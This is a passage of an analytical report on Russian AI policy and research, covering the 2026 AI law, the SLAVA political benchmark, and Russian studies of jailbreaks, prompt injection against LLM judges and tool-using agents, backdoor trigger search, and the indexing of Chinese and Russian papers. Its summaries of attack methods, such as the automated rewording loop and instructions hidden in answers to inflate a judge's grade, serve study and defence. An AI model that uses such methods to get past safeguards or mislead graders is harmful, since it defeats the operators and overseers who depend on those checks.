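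One likely reason is his distinction between "weak" AI, which does only the tasks it was programmed for, and "strong" AI, which doesn't exist yet. This makes loss of control look like a problem for a later technology. But his list of abilities that define strong AI includes planning and communicating in natural language, and chatbots could already do the second very well in January 2025. Russia's 2026 AI law weakens the distinction further by defining large foundation models partly by their ability to match or exceed people at intellectual tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives GigaChat and YandexGPT as examples of such models.

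The programme does include work on aligning models with the state's view of history and politics. ISP RAS and RANEPA built a benchmark called SLAVA (the Russian word for "glory"), with about 14,000 questions on history, social studies, politics and geography. They took some questions from school-leaving and university exams, wrote others using official sources close to the Russian state's position, and graded each question by how provocative it is. The large models they tested answered a low share of the questions correctly. Avetisyan presents the project under the heading "censoring large models". SLAVA tests whether a chatbot gives the approved answers on topics such as wars and borders, but not whether it would deceive its users or resist being switched off.

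No Russian institute clearly has a research programme on alignment in the wider sense or on catastrophic risk from AI. The ISP RAS centre's research lines include neither. The state's third funding round supports work towards more general systems, with "elements of strong AI" among its priorities, but the centres' stated aims are performance, cost and industrial use. This is only weak evidence that nobody in Russia studies these subjects, because a small university group could publish on them in English without a centre or a federal grant. There also seems to be no Russian counterpart to Concordia AI's database that would reveal such papers. The new Skoltech laboratory would be a reasonable place to look first.

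### The 2026 law

Russia's first law devoted to AI makes little use of the idea of trusted AI. The Ministry of Digital Development opened a consultation on a draft in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federation Council adopted Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026). Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a presidential council on civil legislation criticised the original version, which had a different title. That version would have regulated the whole AI market, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The adopted law focuses on large foundation models and omits the original's provisions on trusted models and its detailed rules on who is liable for harm.

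The State Duma passed the bill on 8 July. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the version signed by the president was published on 26 July. The main provisions took effect on 1 September. The law has only 13 articles and applies to models with at least a billion parameters, a threshold low enough to include many models that can run on a laptop.

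It creates two privileged categories of model. A Russian company must develop a "sovereign" model at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A "national" model may contain foreign components if they have an open-source licence, as *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the government's newspaper, explains. Both must process data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country and need confirmation that they comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government still has to set the procedure for that check, and SLAVA would be an obvious candidate for part of it.

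From 1 March 2027, developers of sovereign and national models will have to take security measures, set rules for operating the models, and keep enough technical documentation for others to judge whether they are safe to use. Pepeliaev Group points out that other developers don't have these duties. A company that wants neither status, including a foreign one, can therefore offer a much more capable model without meeting them. In return for meeting the duties, developers can receive state support, and the government may reserve some uses, such as state information systems, for their models. Existing systems that keep their data in Russia have until September 2032 to switch.

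The law's effect on security depends on rules that officials have yet to write. When it passed, the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework and said that deputies must return to its main provisions before the end of the year, according to the State Duma's notice. The government could make the security duties specific by referring to the ISP RAS standard once it is final. Neither law firm's summary mentions a required jailbreak test, whereas Chinese companies have had question banks and pass marks since 2024.

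The law also doesn't directly regulate AI in state security, policing or counterterrorism, which future federal laws or presidential acts may cover, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. At first reading, the bill made the same exception for defence, the Moskva news agency reported.

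## What Russian journals publish on attacks and defences

Russian journals publish original experiments on attacking and defending AI models, and several papers describe their defences in enough detail for an engineer to try them. Most of the language-model experiments use English test data and foreign models. Russian-language tests are more common in work on history and politics. Much of the other work is about protecting computer networks and power grids.

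### A collection of reworded questions

ISP RAS published two linked jailbreak studies in its own journal, the *Proceedings of ISP RAS*. In the earlier one, Alekseevskaia, Arkhipenko and Turdakov (2024), in *Development of a Red-Teaming Dataset for Defending Large Language Models against Attacks*, collected harmful questions that models answer once someone has reworded them. They began with HarmfulQA, an English set of questions that a model should refuse, and put each question through a loop:

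1. A helper model rewords the question.
2. The target model answers the new version.
3. A third model, the judge, decides whether the attack worked.
4. If it worked, the question and answer join the collection. If it failed, a different helper model rewords the question and the loop starts again.

They then tried the collection on ten models.

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% |
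| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87% |
| Qwen2 72B | 86% |
| Qwen-Max | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23% |

All ten models are now obsolete, so the table is of historical interest only, and its results may be imprecise even for 2024. The article doesn't give the number of test questions, but nine of the ten percentages exactly match possible scores on a 30-question test (17 out of 30 is 57%, for example), and the tenth is only a point off. If there were 30 questions, the margin of error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about 18 points either way. A test of that size could separate Claude 3 Haiku from the Llama 3.1 models, but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Llama 3 8B.

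The 100% success rate for Llama 3.1 405B may also be partly automatic, because the article illustrates the loop with this model as the target and the loop keeps only questions that work. The researchers conclude that models refuse the original questions and answer the reworded ones, but they give no success rate for the originals, so we can't tell how much the rewording added.

### Training a model to refuse them

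In 2025 the institute used the same idea to build a defence. In *Developing a Defence for Large Language Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Alekseevskaia, Khaibullin and Turdakov further trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model that already had some safety training.

Each training example combines a reworded question x, a good answer y⁺ from the original dataset, and the bad answer y⁻ that a target model gave to x. The team used all 8,623 examples to train two copies of Llama 2 in different ways.

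One copy went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate reward model gives each answer a single score that estimates how much a person would approve of it, and training changes the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Training also penalises the chatbot for moving too far from a frozen copy of the original. Without that penalty, it could learn to get high scores with strange or useless text.

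The other copy went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to question x, and π₀(y|x) the same probability for the frozen copy. Training lowers the average of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right),$$

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the good answer ten times likelier and the bad one ten times less likely. The expression in the large brackets rises from 0 to about 0.46, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. (The journal's version of the formula leaves the good answer out of the first fraction, apparently by mistake.)

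Before this training, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded on 70% of the questions. DPO reduced the rate to 39% and RLHF to 24%.

The article doesn't mention keeping any test questions out of the training data. If the models trained on the test questions, some of the improvement is memorisation. A harder and more informative test would use questions from a helper model not used in training. The team claims protection only against this type of attack, which is fair, since it tried no others.

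Safety training can make a model less useful, so Alekseevskaia and colleagues also ran 13 standard tests of general ability. The average score rose from 31% to 40% with DPO and to 38% with RLHF. This increase is odd given the results on five of the tests.

| Test | Guessing | Original | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | about 25% | 25% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 25% | 26% | 41% | 33% |
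| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 25% | 21% | 30% | 30% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | – | 65% | 82% | 80% |

Training a model to refuse harmful questions shouldn't improve its knowledge of school science. The original model did no better than guessing on the first four tests, so it may have failed to answer in the format the marking software required. The extra training could have fixed that without adding knowledge. The scores are still some evidence that the defence did no serious damage.

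None of the 13 tests checks whether the model now refuses harmless questions. Such refusals are quite likely, because the attack makes a harmful question sound scientific, and a model could learn to refuse scientific-sounding questions in general. Chinese regulators require companies to test for unnecessary refusals, and a similar test would have been useful here.

### A measure of stability

The ISP RAS studies measure robustness by counting successful attacks. In the Moscow State University thesis on language model robustness, Maloyan looks for a measure that doesn't depend on a particular list of attacks.

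At each step of its answer, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Let D(x, x′) be the amount by which these probabilities change, averaged over the steps, when someone changes the input from x to x′. Let C be the largest value D can take. The stability of a model is then

$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{D(x,x')}{C}\right].$$

The formula takes the largest effect that any nearby change has on the output for each input, then averages these effects over all inputs. R is 1 if no nearby change alters the output, and 0 if every input has a nearby change that alters it as much as possible.

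Maloyan's thesis proves an upper limit on vulnerability only for attacks that stay within a set distance of the original input and for models that give a fixed verdict, such as "answer A is better". It is hard to decide which texts count as "near" the original, as with jailbreaks in general. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, which can be any distance from the original input, the thesis offers a hypothesis instead of a guarantee, in the form of a curve that researchers would have to fit to known attacks.

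R also measures consistency regardless of content, so a model that helped with every harmful request in exactly the same way would score 1. R is difficult to compute because commercial developers don't disclose all of their models' internal probabilities and nobody can test every nearby text. Maloyan therefore uses attack success rates in the experiments. R is carefully defined but has been of little practical use so far, and the defences are the stronger part of the thesis.

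### Committees of judges

Many developers use one language model to grade another's answers. An attacker can hide an instruction in an answer to raise its grade. Maloyan tested such grading models with 200 prompts each and reported error margins, which makes the results easier to assess than those from ISP RAS.

A new attack algorithm, which changes the text step by step and keeps the most successful versions, worked 73.8% of the time on Gemma 3 4B, 58.2% on Llama 3.2 3B, 45.7% on GPT-4 and 42.9% on Claude 3 Opus. Maloyan concludes that open models are more vulnerable than commercial ones. These two open models were also much smaller, but the attack worked almost as often (72.3%) on a version of Gemma nearly seven times as large.

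The thesis overstates how good the new algorithm is. One of the simpler attacks did slightly better on Llama, at 60.1%, although the thesis describes the algorithm as stronger on every model. On GPT-4, the algorithm beat the simplest attack by 13.3 points but the best older attack by only 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 prompts.

The main defence is a committee, in which several different models judge the same answer and the majority decides.

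| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None (Gemma 3 4B) | 73.8% |
| Perplexity filter, the best single filter | 58.4% |
| All filters together | 42.1% |
| Committee of 3 models | 39.4% |
| Committee of 5 models | 26.8% |
| Committee of 7 models | 19.3% |

The theory behind this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of k judges is right with probability r, independently of the others, and k is odd, then the majority is right with probability

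$$P = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i} r^i (1-r)^{k-i}.$$

As with the voting in SmoothLLM, this helps only if r is more than half. Under attack, Gemma is right about 26% of the time, and a majority vote of seven independent judges with that accuracy would be right 8% of the time.

Maloyan acknowledges this condition and attributes the improvement mainly to variety, since an attack that works on one kind of model may fail on another. Not every mixture is varied enough, because attacks on one open model worked on another between 50.5% and 62.6% of the time. A committee of only small open models would probably do much worse. The thesis leaves how much variety is enough to later research.

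It also compares the committees with Gemma, the weakest judge. Attacks on Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded 42.9% of the time, so a committee of three is hardly better than one good judge. A committee of seven is clearly better, but it needs seven answers instead of one. Maloyan suggests calling the committee only when a single judge is unsure, though the thesis gives no figures for the savings. The company Viasat Tech already uses a committee of three to protect a system that ranks recommendations. The models run in parallel, and the delay grew by no more than 15%.

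### Filters, backdoors and agents

Maloyan also tested several layers of protection around a chatbot, using data from an international competition. Instructions to the model, ordinary software filters and a second language model that checked the output reduced attack success from about 90% to between 15% and 25%. No combination blocked all four families of attack. Three disguise the text, and software can counter them by converting the input to a standard form before checking it. This doesn't help against the fourth, which presents a forbidden request as part of a legitimate task. The better defence there is to keep the operator's instructions strictly separate from the user's text.

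A test on backdoors gave a more discouraging result. Given full access to a small model with a backdoor, the best search method found text that set off the backdoor almost every time (0.987 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the text hardly resembled the real trigger, with a similarity score of 0.167, against 0.14 for random guessing. Maloyan concludes that developers should put more effort into checking training data than into looking for backdoors afterwards. That seems right, because a search that powerful might also find text that makes a clean model misbehave, so finding such text wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

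The defence for agents is probably the most practical part of the thesis. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. An indirect prompt injection in one tool's reply may make the agent misuse another tool. Maloyan's software limits the damage in several steps:

- Before the agent reads any outside text, the software fixes a table of the tools it may use and the inputs it may give them. Nothing can extend the table during the session.
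- The software checks a cryptographic signature on each tool call, so that a hostile server can't forge or alter one.
- It rejects any call that the table doesn't allow.
- If the agent writes code, the code runs in an isolated container.

On 847 attack scenarios that Maloyan collected, the defence cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. Checking a tool call takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The defence still works when the model has been completely fooled, but it can't stop an attacker from misusing a tool that the agent needs for its job, such as email. Maloyan wrote both the scenarios and the defence, so a test on someone else's scenarios would be more convincing.

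### A problem with testing detectors

Many applications use a small classifier to catch prompt injections before they reach the chatbot. In *Analysis of the impact of prompt obfuscation* (*Software Systems and Computational Methods*, 2025), Krohin and Gusev, two students at the Higher School of Economics, tested whether disguising a prompt's text gets it past three such detectors. They altered 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a well-known English collection, in 16 ways.

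One of the three detectors flagged 479 of the unaltered requests as injections, another flagged 278, and the third only three. Krohin and Gusev treat the third result as a serious failure. But the AdvBench requests ask for something harmful without trying to override an application's instructions, so a detector built for prompt injection could reasonably let them through and leave the refusal to the chatbot.

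Disguising the requests often made them easier to detect. The third detector, which had missed almost every plain request, flagged nearly all of them after several kinds of character-level change. It seems to react to strange text more than to harmful content. Changing the word order worked better against the first detector, lowering its detection rate from 92% to between 72% and 75%. The students didn't check whether a chatbot would still understand and answer the scrambled requests, and they list this as their next step.

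They also didn't include any harmless messages, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

Russian researchers can run into problems when they borrow English data. For example, one disguise replaces Cyrillic letters with Latin ones, which should not change an English sentence. Two of the detectors flagged the same number of requests as before, but the third flagged 12 fewer, which is harder to explain.

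The journal prints the reviews below the article. One reviewer found no scientific novelty in the first version, and another asked what the students had contributed, since the data, detectors and disguises all came from other people. That is a little harsh, because testing public tools on public data is useful and anyone can repeat it. The missing harmless messages are a bigger problem than the lack of novelty.

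### Networks and power grids

Russian researchers with a background in network security usually work with other kinds of model, such as those that detect intruders in network traffic or faults in a power line. *Protection against Adversarial Attacks Based on a Dynamically Reconfigurable Ensemble* (Gavva and Kalinin, 2026) describes a defence for classifiers that keeps changing which models produce the output.

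Their system has eight models of four types, including two decoys. For each request, it picks three models at random and averages their predictions, so an attacker whose input fools one set of three may face a different set the next time. All eight models also process the input, and the system measures how much their predictions differ. Predictions should be similar for ordinary data, while an adversarial example will probably affect each model differently. The decoys are deliberately oversensitive, so they can signal an attack before the other models' predictions start to differ.

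When the alarm goes off, the system gives a random but plausible answer instead of an error message. This stops attackers from improving an attack by trial and error, because they can't tell whether their last change to the input helped. But an honest user with unusual data could also get a wrong answer without warning, so this defence would be a poor choice for a hospital or a power station.

Gavva and Kalinin tested the system on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic. They report that it stops 95–98% of attacks, lowers accuracy by 1–3 percentage points and increases computing time by 15–25%. An older method, defensive distillation, stopped 30–35% of attacks.

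These figures are hard to interpret because all the main results are ranges and the article doesn't explain how the researchers made the adversarial examples. It lists the worms and other hostile traffic in the dataset, but those are attacks on a network, not on the classifier. The comparison also includes encryption and privacy methods, whose main purpose is to protect data from theft, so they aren't natural alternatives to the other methods. The journal accepted the article ten days after receiving it, which left little time for a referee to question these points.

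The same journal's page *Articles by keywords "Adversarial attacks"* also lists work on medical images and an article on using adversarial changes defensively, to stop software from reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted text websites use to keep out bots.

Power grids get the fullest treatment in an English-language survey in the Russian journal *Informatics and Automation*. In *Analysis of Modern Research on Protection against Adversarial Attacks in Energy Systems*, Kotenko, Saenko and colleagues reviewed 30 earlier surveys and nearly 60 studies on energy. Grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand and wind power, classify faults and detect stolen electricity. Attacks in the studies most often targeted forecasting. A small change to the measurements could lead an operator to prepare for the wrong demand or look for the wrong fault.

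The survey classifies 31 attacks by seven features, such as the type of data and the attacker's goal. It gives each attack a "popularity" score, which is high if many other attacks in the tables share its features. The idea is that one defence might work against a whole group of similar attacks. The name is misleading, because the score doesn't measure how often anyone uses an attack. The highest score goes to an attack that changes a single pixel of an image, although Kotenko and colleagues point out that a common feature of image networks makes it ineffective. The tables also include password guessing and other ordinary computer attacks that have little to do with machine learning.

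The survey is more useful on the practical difficulties of defence. A model trained mostly on average voltages may classify a genuine reading of 5,000 volts as an attack. A filter that removes rare values could therefore hide the emergency the operator most needs to know about. Kotenko and colleagues recommend combining noise reduction, compression and a method of cleaning the input data. Their preliminary experiments suggest that a well-tuned combination almost completely stops three popular attacks.

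Another group studied how damage might spread from one AI system to others. Its article in the *Proceedings of ISP RAS* in 2025 adapts the SIR model, which epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. In its basic form, the model divides a population of N into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R) members:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

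β is the rate of spread and γ is the rate of recovery. If β is three times γ, each infected member passes the disease to three others at first, and the outbreak starts to shrink only when fewer than a third of the population is still susceptible. For AI systems, "infection" would mean damage to a model's integrity and "recovery" its repair. The researchers use the analogy to estimate risks and plan prevention and repair.

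The analogy with contagious disease is reasonable for agents that pass malicious instructions to one another. It is weaker for a backdoored model that thousands of people download from one website, because that is more like a contaminated water supply. In both cases, the results depend on values of β and γ that nobody can yet measure well for AI.

### English data, Russian politics

The reference lists show that this work depends heavily on research in English. All 36 references in the 2025 ISP RAS defence are in English, including the first author's earlier paper on backdoors, as are all 34 in the 2024 article. Gavva and Kalinin cite 18 works, five of them in Russian. Three lists are too few for a general conclusion, but the difference makes sense because Russian specialists have written about attacks on intrusion detectors for years, while the literature on jailbreaks is newer and began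 almost entirely in English.

The test data follow the same pattern. The ISP RAS studies start from English questions, as do Krohin and Gusev. A Sber and AIRI study of attacks on language models, published in the Russian Academy of Sciences' journal *Doklady*, used English and Arabic. By contrast, the Chinese tests of ChatGPT in the *Journal of Software* used Chinese text.

Russian models are also rare in these experiments. None of the ten models in the ISP RAS test is Russian, although millions of Russians are more likely to encounter a local chatbot than Llama 3.1. *Prompt injection*, a 2024 article in a linguistics journal, is an exception: it compares YandexGPT with ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 under several kinds of attack.

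The large Russian-language test in the *Proceedings of ISP RAS* is SLAVA, the benchmark on history and politics. In *SLAVA*, Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues (2025) hope that such tests will help to form "ideological sovereignty". Their team includes Alekseevskaia, the lead author of both jailbreak studies. The institute therefore has people who know how to build jailbreak tests and Russian-language tests, but these articles don't combine the two.

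Neither ISP RAS jailbreak article links to its dataset, so other researchers can't check the results or train their own models on the 8,623 examples. Maloyan's two software certificates record who wrote the programs but don't make the code public.

A Russian version of the ISP RAS test would not be hard to make, and its results would be new to readers in any language. The team could translate the original questions, use helper models that write good Russian, and run the same loop on GigaChat and YandexGPT. People would need to check the judge's decisions, since a judge that works well in English may make more mistakes in Russian.

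## How indexes and literature reviews lose the papers

People who measure AI safety research usually download records from an index, select those that seem to be about safety, and count or read them. A Chinese or Russian article can be lost at any step. The index may omit it, or list it under the wrong language or without an institution, and many literature reviews include only papers in English.

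### Chinese core journals in OpenAlex

Zhang and colleagues compared OpenAlex with Wanfang's records in November 2024, using the 1,987 journals on the Peking University core list. OpenAlex had 734 of the journals (37%). They had published about 6.45 million articles, of which OpenAlex held 1.55 million (24%). For 91% of the 734 journals, it held fewer than half of the articles.

One of the four researchers works for Wanfang, which gave the team access to its full records but has an interest in showing that a free foreign index is incomplete. The gap is too large for this conflict of interest to matter much. CNKI lists 1,979 of the 1,987 journals, so readers in China can find the journals easily.

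Coverage varied by field, from 70% of biology journals to 8% of literature journals. Computing belongs to the class "industrial technology", where OpenAlex had 152 of 446 journals (34%) and 27% of the articles in those 152. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure for the whole class:

$$0.34 \times 0.27 \approx 0.09.$$

OpenAlex therefore held about 9% of the articles in core industrial technology journals. This estimate assumes that the missing journals are as large on average as the ones it covers. If they are half as large, the share rises to about 14%, and if they are twice as large, it falls to about 6%. The class also includes mining, metallurgy and textiles, so coverage of a leading computing journal could be much higher or lower than the average.

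For papers on jailbreaks, 9% is probably too high. It averages all years, but coverage peaked around 2010 and is much lower for recent articles. More than 94% of the records in the sample came from Microsoft Academic Graph, which preceded OpenAlex and closed in 2021. A 2024 article on jailbreaking chatbots had to come through another route, such as the journal's own website, and those routes supplied fewer than 6% of the records.

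Zhang and colleagues searched by ISSN, the number that identifies a journal, which missed some articles. They found another 192,108 through the DOI, a permanent identifier for a single paper. Adding all of these would raise the total by only about an eighth.

Some of the errors affect computing directly. OpenAlex merges a journal of Xidian University, which specialises in electronics and computing, with an unrelated website that uses the same ISSN. Anyone who downloads the journal's records also gets articles from a publication that may be fraudulent.

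### What happened to the CNKI records

Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, investigated a fall in OpenAlex's count of Chinese papers in English. The count rose until it matched the American one in 2011, then fell steeply to a low in 2016. Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years.

The researchers checked whether OpenAlex had wrongly placed foreign institutions in China, which was one possible explanation. They found 301 institutions that had papers in 2011 but none in 2016, looked at the 50 largest, and confirmed that all 50 were in China.

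There is strong evidence for the other explanation, a change in sources. In OpenAlex, 4,506 journals had Chinese papers from 2011 but none from 2016, and 92% of the 2011 papers in those journals had come from CNKI. CNKI supplied 60–70% of China's records for papers published from 2003 to 2011, 35% for 2014 and almost none for 2016. When the researchers removed the CNKI records, the rise and fall disappeared.

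Zheng and colleagues checked 700 of these "English" papers by hand and found that 99% were actually in Chinese. From 2016 onwards, OpenAlex has almost the same number of Chinese papers in English as Web of Science and Scopus. Research on jailbreaking chatbots began after 2016, so an analyst who uses OpenAlex to study Chinese work on the subject sees mainly the papers that Chinese researchers publish in English.

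Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI tightened its restrictions on overseas users, which would have stopped foreign software from collecting its records. They call their evidence circumstantial because they couldn't see how either CNKI or OpenAlex handled the data.

OpenAlex would probably struggle to get complete records of Chinese papers even if CNKI lifted its restrictions. Crossref, the main international registry of DOIs, lets anyone download its records in bulk. The Chinese DOI agencies offer no easy equivalent, and their records have no fields for abstracts or reference lists. Many Chinese journals also assign a DOI when they publish an article but activate it only later.

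These barriers affect indexes more than individual readers. Someone abroad who knows of a Chinese survey can often open it on the journal's website, but an index needs millions of records in a standard form.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that analysts might exclude the CNKI records. This is sensible for studying trends, because a source included only intermittently creates false trends, but it also removes most of the Chinese-language work that OpenAlex collected. They recommend that anyone looking for research in other languages also check the national databases.

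### Wrong languages and missing institutions

An indexed article may still be hard to find. All the articles in Zhang and colleagues' sample came from journals that publish in Chinese, but OpenAlex labelled 92% of them as English and 5% as Chinese. A few had labels such as Korean, Vietnamese or Danish. OpenAlex's software determined the language from the title and abstract, and many Chinese journals provide both in English.

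For *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024), Céspedes and colleagues checked the languages of 6,836 articles by hand. They estimated that OpenAlex held nearly three times as many Russian articles as its labels indicated, and about twice as many Chinese ones. English accounted for 68% of articles instead of the stated 75%, compared with 96.4% in Web of Science. A later review, *OpenAlex* (2025), attributes such labeling errors to the language-detection software and to journals that print articles or abstracts in more than one language.

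An analyst who trusted OpenAlex's language labels could conclude that Chinese scientists had almost stopped writing in Chinese. OpenAlex has acknowledged the problem and has since improved its language detection, which helps people find the articles it holds but not those it never collected.

Papers can also be lost when an index doesn't record their authors' institutions, which analysts usually use to assign a paper to a country. OpenAlex had identified an institution for only 44% of the articles in the Chinese sample. It holds about nine of every 100 industrial technology articles in the core journals, and if the 44% rate applies to those too, analysts can assign only about four of the nine to China. Many of the records from CNKI's English site also list only the first author.

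Only 7% of the records had a reference list, so most citations from one Chinese article to another are missing. A survey that many Chinese researchers cite could appear to have hardly any citations, and an analyst who looked only at highly cited papers would miss it.

### AI safety articles by country

The most widely available comparison of countries comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. In its figures for 2019–2024, the United States is well ahead of China.

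| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of the world total | 21% | 12% |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Average citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Articles among the most cited 10% | 1,643 | 916 |

Russia isn't among the top ten countries. Japan is tenth with 931 articles.

According to ETO's *Documentation*, the figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract, so an article written in Chinese qualifies if the journal adds an English abstract. Nearly 90% of the Chinese articles that Zhang and colleagues matched between OpenAlex and Wanfang had an English title. The share may be lower among articles missing from OpenAlex, but the English requirement alone probably excludes few papers from the main computing journals.

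The bigger problem is that none of the five sources ETO combines (OpenAlex, The Lens, arXiv, Semantic Scholar and Papers with Code) is a Chinese database. Any gaps in OpenAlex that the other four don't fill carry over into ETO's count. Earlier versions of ETO's data covered Chinese journals better, but ETO reports that it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to those sources. It blames Chinese policies, without specifying which ones, and warns users not to draw definitive conclusions about China's total output.

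The American lead is 5,057 articles over six years, or about 843 a year. China's Chinese-language journals in the natural sciences publish nearly a million articles a year. If one in a thousand were an AI safety article missing from ETO's data, China would be ahead. ETO defines safety broadly enough to include explainability and unwanted bias, so an article on explaining a medical image classifier could count. Nobody has counted the missing articles, so the ranking is uncertain.

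ETO's software also misjudges whether some articles are about safety. Staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to train and test it. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and matched the staff's labels 75% of the time, so people also disagree about what counts as safety. In tests, 73.1% of the articles the software selected were relevant, and it found 79.8% of the relevant ones. If those rates held for China, about 4,950 of the 6,772 articles would be about safety, and the software would have missed about 1,250 others. The true total would be about 6,200, because the two kinds of error largely cancel out.

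The rates could well be worse for Chinese papers. The software was trained partly on English keywords, so it may miss papers whose English abstracts use "security" instead of "safety".

Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covered about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, and American authors contributed to 30% of them, or roughly 13,500. The newer edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, a much busier year for the field, but has fewer American articles. This can't reflect a real decline in American research, and is probably mostly due to ETO changing its sources and its method of identifying institutions in August 2025. Because of these changes, China's 12% share in both editions isn't good evidence that its real share stayed the same.

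### Russian journals in the indexes

Mokhnacheva (2025), in *Russia in the Global Array of Scientific Publications*, compared Russia's output in OpenAlex, The Lens and Web of Science from 2014 to 2023. OpenAlex held the most Russian publications in every year. The Lens and OpenAlex hold similar numbers of publications worldwide, but Russia's share of The Lens rose above 1% only in 2021 and 2022. Mokhnacheva suggests this may be because The Lens loses information about authors' countries, collects different material, or is biased against Russian documents.

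The figures for computing are less consistent. These are the numbers of Russian publications from 2019 to 2023 in five categories.

| Category | OpenAlex | The Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Information systems | 24,493 | 1,199 |
| Computer networks and communications | 5,363 | 1,018 |
| Computational theory and mathematics | 4,509 | 654 |
| Computer science applications | 548 | 8,984 |
| Theoretical computer science | 103 | 2,657 |

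The Lens leads in two of the five categories, probably because the databases sort similar papers differently. In total, OpenAlex has about 35,000 papers and The Lens about 14,500, although some papers may be counted in more than one category. An analyst who searched one category in one database could get a very different count from an analyst who chose another category or database. ETO also uses OpenAlex, which partly offsets the weakness of The Lens.

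Mokhnacheva counted papers by their authors' country, so a Moscow researcher's article in a Dutch journal counts as Russian. The figures therefore don't show how well OpenAlex covers journals published in Russia. Measuring that coverage would require a test like the one for China, perhaps starting with the journals on the VAK list, and no such study seems to exist.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Céspedes and colleagues' estimate suggests that OpenAlex holds many Russian-language articles under the wrong label, which is a smaller problem than not having them. Russian journals may also get into OpenAlex more easily than Chinese ones, because OpenAlex takes much of its data from Crossref, and a journal that registers its DOIs there supplies records automatically. But Zheng and colleagues list Russia, China and Indonesia as countries whose coverage differs inconsistently between OpenAlex and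 Web of Science.

The commercial databases are more selective, and they have long differed in their coverage of Russian journals. *Trends in Russian research output indexed in Scopus and Web of Science* (2018) found that the growth of Russia's output in Scopus came largely from Russian-language articles, many in journals that Scopus had only recently added. It also found that the two databases' lists of the 25 largest Russian-language journals in 2016 differed substantially. Neither database is meant to be comprehensive. By comparison, eLibrary indexed 4,755 Russian journals in 2017, according to Sterligov (2017) in *The Monster Ten You Have Never Heard of*.

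Until May 2022, foreign readers could search RSCI, the selection of leading Russian journals, in English or Russian on the Web of Science platform. Clarivate then removed it, and only the citation counts remain, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Russian Science Citation Index* (2024). Scopus still considers new Russian journals, so foreign readers are more likely to find them there.

Errors in OpenAlex may also affect Russian authors. Kosyakov and Kochetkov think some scores in the draft state register of foreign journals probably come from an index built partly on OpenAlex data. They couldn't check the scores because the data weren't public. If OpenAlex doesn't record where a journal's authors work, the journal could get a lower level and lose Russian submissions for no scientific reason.

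### Reviews that accept only English

Literature reviews add their own filters. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviews research on how well safety training works in languages with little training data. The researchers searched Semantic Scholar, arXiv and OpenAlex with English keywords and found about 1,500 papers. Removing duplicates and using software to filter by date and keywords left 242. A language model, Claude Sonnet, narrowed these to 70, and the researchers chose the final 50.

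They included only papers written in English and excluded those that studied safety only in English. A study of how models behave in Chinese could qualify, but only if it was written in English. The *Journal of Software* article that tested ChatGPT on altered Chinese text seems to meet the other criteria, since it is recent, reports experiments, and deals with the robustness of a language model in a language other than English. It would still be excluded because it is written in Chinese, and the search might not have found it at all.

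Reviewers have a practical reason for such a rule, since they can't assess a method they can't read. Lemofouet and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they may have missed locally published work. But the practical reason is weaker than it used to be, because the model that screened their English abstracts could also have screened abstracts in Chinese or Russian. Reviewers could at least list the promising papers for someone else to assess.

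Other surveys instead include only papers from certain venues. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how safety research treats racism, classified 69,290 papers from ten international conferences between 2020 and 2025. It counted 2,182 safety papers, with the annual number rising from 34 to 1,282. It left out journals, workshops and preprints, so Chinese and Russian researchers appear only if they presented a paper at one of the ten conferences.

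This approach misses work in English too. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Researchers publish much of that work as preprints and company reports, so the true total is certainly higher.

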